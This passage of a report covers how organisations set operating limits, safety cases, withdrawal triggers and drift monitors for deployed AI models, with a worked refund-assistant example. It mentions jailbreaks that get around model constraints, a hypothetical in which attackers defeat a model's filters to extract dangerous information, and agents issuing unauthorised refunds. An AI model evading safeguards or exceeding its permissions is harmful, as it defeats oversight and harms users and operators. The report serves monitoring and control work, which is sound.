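The distinction matters because a model can fail on a familiar input in approved conditions and succeed on an unfamiliar one. For the refund assistant, equivalent monitors might check which account and tools are in use, whether a message resembles past refund requests, and whether a proposed refund matches the order record.

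Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone of normal approaches, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within 4 degrees to either side. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values from the model's last layer before the output with those from earlier correct detections. The model made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages in the table are shares of all the test images.

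| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. The error rate among the images they let through was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% for all images. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the ODD monitor, since engineers want to reject images from outside the cone even when the model happens to be right.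 Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the change. Under the mildest noise, the model was wrong on 31.9% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of those errors, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about an eighth of the errors. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only about a sixth of the errors. A monitor's effectiveness evidently depends a good deal on the type of problem.

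### Why open-ended use is harder

The ODD is hard to write even for narrow tasks such as landing, weld inspection and collision avoidance. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating domain, because a model can learn from examples instead. Requiring a complete ODD may therefore mean requiring the specification whose absence led them to use a learned model.

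A general-purpose model is the extreme case. A chat model accepts any text, and *Sapien* (2026) describes personal assistants that take on many kinds of tasks from plain-language requests. *Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery agents, identifies a basic mismatch between a model that can generate anything and a laboratory with strict limits.

Nobody has a short list of measurements that predicts when a general-purpose model will fail in a conversation. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of possible inputs. A landing aircraft's camera can also produce more images than anyone could list, but six numbers describe the aircraft's position and attitude in the landing cone, and other instruments can measure them. In a conversation, some of the most important facts are who the user is and what they will do with the answer, and often the provider's only evidence is what the user types,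 which may be false.

Deriving the envelope from data does not solve this problem. In a test with only five parameters and sparse data, the domain that Christensen and colleagues derived with their standard width setting and a fixed threshold overlapped the true one by less than 3% of their combined volume. A different setting raised that to 59%, but an operator would not know which setting to trust without already knowing the true domain. Wiesbrock's method requires engineers to keep dividing situations into classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class. He concedes that they can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Checking whether an input is unlike the training data is probably also less informative for a model whose training text covers most subjects that people write about.

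These difficulties count against defining a complete ODD for the model's inputs. An organisation can still set an envelope by limiting the model's application, tools or behaviour.

### Limiting the application

Khlaaf proposes leaving the model general and writing an ODD for each use. If its assistant handles only refunds, the retailer need not know how the model handles poetry or medical questions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formalises this approach. An organisation would certify an agent for an envelope that includes its permitted actions, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, and one of four levels of autonomy.

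*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for language-model agents with five dimensions: physical surroundings, quality of perception, context such as time of day, authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. Leaving the domain triggers a minimal risk condition, as it would in a robotaxi. The paper acknowledges that the dimensions may interact but would certify each independently. That is risky because an agent's safe level of access may depend on whose data it is handling, just as a car's safe speed depends on the rain.

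Limiting the application works well for a product with one purpose, but it does little for a personal assistant that people buy because it will attempt almost anything. It also gives the provider of the underlying model no limit of its own. Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse in ten thousand applications. Each customer sees only its own small share of the failures, and the update may breach some customers' envelopes but not others'. The provider still has to decide whether to roll back the update for everyone.

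### Limiting tools and permissions

An organisation can also limit what the model can affect without restricting what people discuss with it. Software can enforce such limits whatever the model generates. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 16 production systems that let a person restrict an agent's access to things like tools, files and networks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, starts with network access turned off. In *Mozi*, an agent that searches the literature should not be able to start expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data.

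However, the limit has to be in the software, because rules in plain language are easy to write but depend on the model to obey them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a 2026 security incident, in which the agents were held by the boundary their operator could enforce rather than the one it had intended. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a "behavioral envelope" for software built around agents, likewise concedes that the envelope is only as useful as the software is reliable at evaluating its policies.

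Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing a permitted tool, for example by issuing an unauthorised refund. Actions that each stay within a limit can also add up to a large exposure. With a cap of $50 per refund, 10,000 sessions a day with one refund each could still pay out $500,000. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want the envelope to cover simultaneous actions, the order of actions and the total at stake. They also note that a recommendation can have serious consequences even if the agent takes no action itself. A chat model with no tools can give dangerous medical advice.

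### Limiting behaviour

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These specifications can apply to every conversation, even on subjects nobody anticipated, so they cover the open-ended use that the other two approaches leave out.

Khlaaf's report makes a strong argument against relying on the developer's specification. In safety engineering, a system that does what its designers intended may still be unsafe, because the intended behaviour can itself cause harm. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 m/s². A car could meet the lane requirement and still cause a crash. A model could likewise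 follow its specification and cause harm that the specification doesn't cover. The remedy is to analyse the hazards separately, but for a general-purpose model this again raises the problem of listing its uses.

Conformity is also a matter of degree. *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) points out that language models enforce their constraints probabilistically and so remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around those constraints. For most kinds of conduct, the limit therefore has to be a rate of violations, unless a single violation is serious enough to trigger withdrawal.

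An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group, though. Wiesbrock imagines a rail system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He concludes that testers must check the limit for each group. A chat model's provider could check it for each kind of request, such as medical questions or coding.

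Testing each kind of request separately against the refund assistant's limit of 1 in 10,000, with the same error allowances, would take 315,000 graded conversations per kind, or 6.3 million for twenty kinds. Human graders could not keep up with that for every new version, so the provider would have to rely largely on automated graders and allow for their mistakes. It could reduce the grading by accepting looser limits for less serious failures, or by combining the approaches, for example by not giving the general assistant the payment tool and testing the refund product separately.

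## How can a limit be written so that a breach is a matter of fact?

The retailer's refund assistant has a limit of one unauthorised refund per 10,000 sessions, but the limit does not specify when to withdraw the assistant. A rule such as "withdraw the assistant if it becomes unsafe" would leave that open to dispute. After a week with twelve unauthorised refunds in 70,000 sessions, the manager who runs the assistant could argue that the number might be bad luck, that a clerk caused two of the refunds, and that the engineers need a few more days. A usable trigger settles these points in advance, so that two people who read the same logs will agree on whether it has fired.

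| Part of the trigger | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Refunds the assistant approves against the written refund policy, whether or not the money has left |
| Population | All live customer sessions, excluding tests |
| Time window | Consecutive blocks of three days, about 30,000 sessions each |
| Threshold | Eight such approvals in a block (the approved limit works out at three) |
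| Safety margin | From eight to about 60 a block, where the retailer expects serious losses |
| Evidence | An automatic check of every refund against the order record, which a clerk confirms; a case still open after 24 hours counts as a breach |
| Response | Suspension, with clerks handling all refunds |
| Person responsible | The duty operations manager or a named deputy, who needs no further approval |
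| Deadline | One hour after the eighth case counts |
| Return condition | Engineers have repaired the cause, and the assistant has made at most three wrong approvals in 78,000 sessions in which it only drafts and clerks decide |

These numbers are invented. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and errors are independent, the count reaches eight in about 1.2% of blocks, which means roughly three false suspensions every two years. If the rate is five times the limit, the count reaches eight in 98% of blocks. The rule is worse at detecting smaller increases, and a rate of twice the limit triggers it in only 26% of blocks. Whether a lower threshold would be better depends on how much harm false suspensions do compared with missed increases.

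The retailer uses up part of the safety margin while it confirms the evidence, much as a car does while handing over to its driver. Suppose the rate jumps to 20 wrong approvals a day. The eighth comes after about ten hours, confirmation can take another day, and the manager then has an hour to act. The assistant will have approved about 29 wrong refunds by then, at a total cost of less than $1,500 if each refund is capped at $50. A retailer with no cap could not afford to wait a day for a clerk to confirm the evidence.

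Without the rule about open cases, an overworked or reluctant clerk could keep the count at seven indefinitely by never finishing the eighth check.

### Attaching each measurement to a claim

The quantities to count should come from the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. The scope corresponds closely to the limits on conditions in an operating envelope. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them for frontier AI "nascent".

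UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to link the safety case to live data. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and somebody has to work out what the argument missed. On this definition, "camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not yet an SPI, because nobody can tell whether 1% is good enough until the safety case specifies what the other sensors must catch. Cornering smoothness is usually not an SPI either, because it mostly concerns comfort.

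The refund assistant's safety case might contain these claims, among others:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant approves at most one refund against policy per 10,000 sessions | Confirmed wrong approvals | 8 in three days | Lagging |
| The payment tool stops every refund above $50 | Larger refunds that get through | 1 | Lagging |
| The assistant rarely tries to exceed the cap | Attempts that the tool blocks | 20 a day | Leading |
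| Clerks catch wrong drafts | Planted errors that clerks miss | 5 in 100 | Leading |

Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, while leading indicators give warning before a serious loss. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The reason, given in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), is that no developer should release a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before correcting it. Koopman (2021) suggests leading indicators such as how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how often inspections find maintenance defects.

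Some thresholds have to change together. If the retailer raised the cap from $50 to $200, it would need clerks who miss fewer errors. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI developers pair each threshold on a signal of risk with a minimum strength for the safeguard. A trigger can then fire because the safeguard has weakened, even if the model has not changed.

Ratiu's group notes that a claim can be false even when none of its indicators has fired, and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to give each one an indicator. They suggest monitoring the indicators too, for example by recording every loss that occurred without warning. If the retailer suspends its assistant for wrong approvals and neither leading indicator moved beforehand, it needs better ones.

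UL 4600 also requires engineers to link each measurement to the product version that produced it, and to reconsider the indicators when they update the software. This is awkward for AI models, which change often. A three-day count that spans an update mixes two versions, but if the count restarts with each update and the team releases one every two days, it may never reach eight. The retailer should probably keep one count for each version and another across all versions, and withdraw the model if either reaches the limit.

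### Incidents as weakened claims

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases a reporting duty on the same structure. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would write a safety case limited to threats to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure in a particular way. If the developer then found a user getting such help to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report the incident whether or not the attack succeeded.

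Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to various harms. Staff with no expertise in water systems might be unable to judge what is plausible when someone uses their model to attack a water treatment plant. With a safety case, the developer does much of that thinking before release.

Ortega acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. First, it rewards developers for making few claims, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. He suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but "unacceptable" brings back much of the vagueness the definition was meant to remove. Second, he leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. An SPI's threshold would settle that for measurable claims.

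Evidence can weaken a claim without disproving it. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident does not disprove the claim, because it may be the one allowed. A fleet with exactly that incident rate has a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million km, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. It would be reasonable to report every incident and to restrict the fleet if a third occurs within that distance.

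### What a run without failures shows

If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Drug-safety staff call this the rule of three and use it when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

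To show with 95% confidence that the refund assistant fails less than once in 10,000 sessions, the retailer therefore needs 30,000 clean sessions, or three days of traffic. That is far fewer than the 315,000 sessions that Wiesbrock's formula gave for the same limit. The difference is that Wiesbrock's formula also protects a good model from failing the test. An assistant that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without a failure. Allowing some failures makes the test longer and fairer:

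| Failures allowed | Sessions needed | Days of traffic | Chance that a model at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 8 | 45% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 17 | 76% |

The retailer's return condition uses the row with three failures as a compromise. The condition also has to specify where the sessions come from, because a suspended assistant has no live traffic. Letting the assistant draft refunds while clerks make every decision produces realistic sessions without putting money at risk.

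The value of a clean record also depends on how thoroughly failures were searched for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the retailer's check catches only 60% of wrong approvals, the retailer needs 50,000 apparently clean sessions instead of 30,000 to establish the same bound. The bound is also much looser for small groups. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, 30,000 clean sessions include 1,500 in Spanish, which show only that the failure rate for that group is below 20 in 10,000.

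For catastrophic behaviour, counting clean sessions is not a practical way to show that the failure rate is low enough. The retailer would need 30 million clean sessions, or about eight years, to show a rate below one in 10 million. A large provider has far more traffic, but also far more opportunities for failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand clean test queries are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

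A behaviour that would be intolerable even once needs a single-event trigger, which fires on one confirmed case rather than on a rate. For the refund assistant, this might be the disclosure of another customer's payment details. If even one case would be a disaster, the trigger has to respond to something earlier, such as an attempt that a filter blocked. A severity scale, like those used for jailbreaks, can help separate the attempts that matter from the rest.

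### Warning signs from before the event

Jones and colleagues found a way to get an earlier warning from test queries that produced no harmful output. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query succeeded. Many queries that seem harmless have a small chance of producing that behaviour. Most of the risk lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will receive some with even higher ones.

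The group found that −log Q falls roughly as a power of n, where Q is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Suppose the worst 1% of test queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Going from 1% to 0.1% then multiplies −log Q by two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase in n does the same, the worst query in 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance of producing the behaviour, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A provider could set a trigger on that forecast and act before anyone has seen a failure.

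The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A trigger built on such a forecast therefore needs a safety margin well over tenfold. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which is doubtful if attackers adapt.

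Other methods make the model produce rare failures more often in testing, then correct the estimate to account for this. Ordinary sampling of a sufficiently rare behaviour will almost certainly give an estimate of zero, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes. Its method samples from a deliberately skewed version of the model's output and weights the results to undo the skew, but so far it has been applied only to a tiny model that writes children's stories. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look likely to end badly. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

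All of these estimates depend on which prompts the tester uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that changing the model that defined the reference set of prompts moved the estimated probability of a behaviour by up to a factor of 100 in either direction. The estimates also depend on how a failure is defined, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recalculates its forecast of incidents under each definition it considers. A trigger set at "one in a million" therefore means very little unless it also specifies the prompts and the definition of a failure.

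### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit caps a model's failure rate, while a relative limit caps how much worse the model may be than something else, usually its previous version. Relative limits are useful when nobody knows what rate is acceptable, or when some failures would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients, partly because finding no liver problems in that many would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The study also had a comparison group because some liver problems were expected in these patients anyway.

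Comparing a model with the previous version running alongside takes more data than checking it against a fixed limit. Suppose the retailer wants an 80% chance of noticing that failures have doubled from one to two in 10,000, with a 5% chance of a false trigger. It needs about 80,000 sessions to check the model against a fixed limit, but about 185,000 sessions on each version to compare the two, because it then has to estimate both failure rates.

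Relative limits can also drift. If each version may fail 5% more often than the one before, then after twenty updates the assistant could fail more than two and a half times as often as the original without ever breaching the limit. The retailer can prevent this by comparing every update with the same approved version.

Breaches of the two kinds of limit also require different responses. If the new version fails more often than the old one on the same traffic, rollback should help. If a wave of fraud has pushed both versions over the absolute limit, rollback won't help, and the retailer has to restrict or suspend the assistant. A retailer that can collect enough data for both limits should have both.

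### When a threshold needs judgement

Some limits are hard to express as numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has separate criteria for thresholds defined in words and thresholds defined in numbers. A numerical limit is harder to argue with under commercial pressure, but it covers only what the people who set it thought to measure, and staff may learn to keep the number within the limit without reducing the risk.

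Experts may also know things that a simple count leaves out. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that the 3/n bound can backfire when people use it as a best estimate in later calculations. Suppose the previous version of the assistant made five errors in 100,000 sessions, and a minor update has run for 1,000 sessions without one. The bound is 30 errors in 10,000 sessions, but if the old record is a fair guide to the new version, the best estimate is about 0.5. A retailer that used the bound to predict its losses might withdraw a sound assistant. This argument depends on how similar the two versions are, though, and updates that looked minor have caused trouble before.

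According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, feared that giving up "binary thresholds" could let risk grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

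A limit can rely on expert judgement and still make a breach a matter of fact if it defines the breach by how the experts vote. Their votes can be checked even by people who disagree with them. The retailer might name three reviewers who do not report to the assistant's manager, and have each write an opinion within 24 hours of a serious complaint, before seeing the others'. The retailer suspends the assistant if at least two reviewers find that it misled a customer about their legal rights, or if fewer than two reply in time.

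### Matching responses to triggers

O'Brien and colleagues offer the most detailed menu of responses. Their five groups contain twenty options in all. A developer can limit access to an approved list of users, cap the number of prompts, shorten the amount of text the model can take into account, filter its output, remove its tools, or stop it from setting its own sub-goals. In a shutdown, the developer can cut power to the machines that run the model, and can bar itself from redeploying it until an independent review approves. The refund assistant needs only a few of these:

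| Observation | Response | Who acts, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool blocks 20 attempts in a day to exceed the cap | Engineers investigate; the assistant stays in service | Engineering lead, same day |
| Four wrong approvals in a day | Restriction: the assistant drafts and clerks decide | Software, at once |
| Failure rate above the relative limit | Rollback to the approved version | Engineering lead, four hours |
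| Eight wrong approvals in a three-day block | Suspension | Duty manager, one hour |
| One confirmed disclosure of another customer's payment details | Suspension | Any clerk, at once |

The restriction can have a sensitive threshold because it causes little disruption. An assistant exactly at its limit would trigger the restriction on about 2% of days, and one at five times the limit on about 73%. Any clerk can suspend the assistant, just as any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop the line, an example O'Brien and colleagues use. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic responses where people would be too slow and the threshold is clear.

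Their framework has four stages, adapted from American guidance on computer security incidents. In preparation, the developer models threats, sets thresholds, assigns authority and arranges fallbacks. In monitoring and analysis, it gathers data and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the harm, works on the cause and moves customers to the fallbacks, starting with those whose services are critical to safety. In recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore service and reviews what went wrong. Almost everything in a trigger, including the condition for restoring service, belongs in the preparation stage.

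They treat emergency shutdown as a normal precaution in industries where continued operation could be catastrophic, citing nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts. But they expect it to hurt customers much more than a targeted restriction would, and think regulators may have to create incentives for developers to use it. In one of their scenarios, attackers defeat a model's filters and extract dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The developer considers restricting access to trusted customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those accounts, and removes the model for everyone. They want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also advise developers to write exceptions into service contracts, so that a promise of uptime does not push them to restore a dangerous model.

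In the scenario of the hijacked requests, the point at which the limit fires depends on which answers it counts. About 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with the user's request, and an hour later the figure is 30%. An automatic limit then cuts off access for most users because 3% of responses count as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the faulty answers, since the rest go straight into other software. If the 3% is a share of all answers, the limit could not have fired until the true failure rate reached 30%. If it is a share of the answers that people saw, the limit would probably have fired almost immediately. The scenario does not specify which share it uses, but a real trigger would have to.

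Their sample threshold for biological weapons is also less definite than it looks, because it sets no standard of proof and no deadline. It requires "demonstrable evidence" that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent by similar means. The prescribed action begins with an emergency meeting, though the likely outcome is named: only safety-critical users keep access, and everyone else gets an older model.

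The framework is an early proposal from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and its illustrative cases are invented. It applies only to models whose developer controls access, because nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them. Parts of it now have counterparts in official rules, but the paper's influence on them is hard to judge. A Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies in September 2025 that also have four stages, but Zhang and colleagues trace those stages to the country's general emergency law.

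By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Reporting rules have become more exact than rules on withdrawal. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's equivalent will allow 72 hours from January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can meet these deadlines by telling an authority, without withdrawing the model.

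## How can an organisation tell that a model has left its envelope?

An organisation can check most limits on conditions directly from its logs, which record the accounts and tools the model used. Limits on behaviour are harder to check, because somebody has to establish that an output was wrong. The retailer can do this within a day by comparing each refund with the order record, but a bank that lends on a model's advice waits much longer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so the bank learns only after a year how well the model predicted its new customers' defaults. Until then, banks watch for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

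### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct answer to any input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, but the mix of inputs that go with each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes.

| Kind of drift | Example for the refund assistant |
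|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | After Christmas, more customers ask about gifts |
| Label shift (frequency of outcomes) | A larger share of claims is fraudulent, but fraudulent messages read as they always did |
| Concept drift (the relation between them) | The retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, so some requests that deserved a refund no longer do |

These kinds of change often occur together. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, in which more people have the disease and its symptoms may also change as it mutates or as patients take partly effective drugs. The model can also change while the requests and the right answers stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026.

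### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the inputs into categories and compares each category's current share pᵢ with its original share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose half of all refund requests used to concern clothing and half electronics, and the split is now 60/40. Clothing contributes 0.1 × ln(1.2) = 0.018 and electronics −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, so the index is about 0.04.

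*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" and the index's usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. Under these thresholds, a bank takes no action if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is higher. If two categories start out equal, the index reaches 0.10 when the split shifts to about 66/34 and 0.25 when it shifts to about 74/26.

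These thresholds don't account for sample size. If the population has not changed, chance produces an average index of about (B − 1)/n for B categories and n customers, which is 0.18 for ten categories and 50 customers. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten categories and no change in the population, the index exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time with 50 customers and less than 1% of the time with 100.

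Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.10. Samples of 500 customers almost never reached 0.25, which the group counts as a failure to detect the shift. But a large sample from that population should score well below 0.25, so their objection is really to where Lewis put the threshold.

In large samples, an ordinary significance test flags shifts too small to matter. With 10,000 requests a day, the retailer would find a shift from 50/50 to 51/49 statistically significant at the 5% level, though one percentage point hardly matters. Potgieter and colleagues therefore want the organisation to decide in advance how far any category's share may move, for example by 5 percentage points, and to test whether the shift exceeds that tolerance. The critical values for their test depend on the sample size and the number of categories.

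The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a numerical quantity, such as the length of a message, without sorting it into categories. F(z) is the share of messages with at most z words, and the statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares at any length:

D = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_old(z)|

If 50% of the old messages and 62% of the new ones have at most 40 words, the gap at 40 words is 0.12, so D is at least 0.12. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, D must reach about 0.19 with 100 messages in each set, but only about 0.02 with 10,000 in each.

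The test handles one quantity at a time. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes applying it to each dimension of the data separately, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. Separate tests can still miss a change in how quantities relate to each other. If Spanish messages become longer and English ones shorter, the overall distribution of lengths and the share of each language may both stay the same.

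The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the dimensions together. For text, software first converts each message into a list of numbers. A function called a kernel then scores how similar two messages are. The kernel in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical messages and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The estimate uses average scores over pairs of different messages:

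MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 among the old messages, 0.6 among the new ones, and 0.5 between the two sets, then MMD² is 0.2. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD(P, Q) as sup E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)], where X comes from P and Y from Q. This is the largest gap between the two averages that any function f can produce, where the kernel fixes the class of functions and the definition caps their size. MMD has no natural unit, so analysts usually set a threshold by pooling the old and new messages, splitting them at random many times, and seeing what values arise by chance.

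### Why a change in inputs is a poor reason to withdraw a model

Input drift is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. The refund assistant may handle gift returns as well as other returns, in which case the January rush is harmless however large the index gets. An update can break the assistant while customers send the same messages as before, and a new return policy can make previously correct answers wrong as soon as it takes effect.

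Podkopaev and Ramdas show how hard it is to guess which input changes will harm a model's accuracy. They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on altered ones. Of the three alterations, only moving the digits around consistently did serious damage to accuracy, although it looks the mildest to a human eye. Motion blur and a zigzag line drawn across the image were much less harmful. In a second experiment, with colour photographs and three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A sensitive test for changes in the inputs would probably have raised an alarm in all six cases.

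An index can also move because of a change in how data is recorded. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender looks up everybody's credit file for marketing purposes. A model that treats recent credit enquiries as a warning sign then rates every customer as riskier, though the customers have not changed. Someone looking only at the index cannot distinguish this from a real change in who is applying. A summary figure can also hide drift. If a change in one attribute lowers applicants' predicted risk and a change in another raises it, the average prediction may stay the same.

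Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift detection feasible and think the harder question is what to do after detecting it. For most models, the sensible response to input drift alone is an investigation. Input drift can be measured with little effort and without knowing the correct answers, so it is a useful early warning while the organisation waits for evidence about errors.

### Tracking errors while checking continuously

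Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing for a rise in the error rate, since that is what matters. Running a standard significance test every day produces too many false alarms. If each day's test uses fresh data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two weeks is 51%. Adding each day's data to the previous days' slows this growth but does not stop it. In one demonstration, they drew up to 1,000 random values with a known mean and repeatedly recalculated an ordinary lower bound with a nominal 10% error rate. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it only once, but when they checked continuously, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks fixes the problem but makes the test slow to detect real changes.

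Their method works as follows:

1. The organisation chooses an error to track, a tolerated increase ε, and a permitted chance δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. It uses a labelled sample from the original conditions to calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate. The chance that U is too low is at most δ/2.
3. As it checks live cases, it recalculates a lower bound Lₜ on the live error rate after t cases. The chance that this bound is ever too high, at any t, is at most δ/2.
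4. It raises the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the live error rate never exceeds the original one by more than ε, the chance that this procedure ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however often and however long the organisation checks. A sequence of bounds with this property is called a confidence sequence. The version for drifting data requires only that the cases are independent and that each case's loss (the score for an error) has a fixed maximum. The correct answers may arrive late and in batches. The organisation can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

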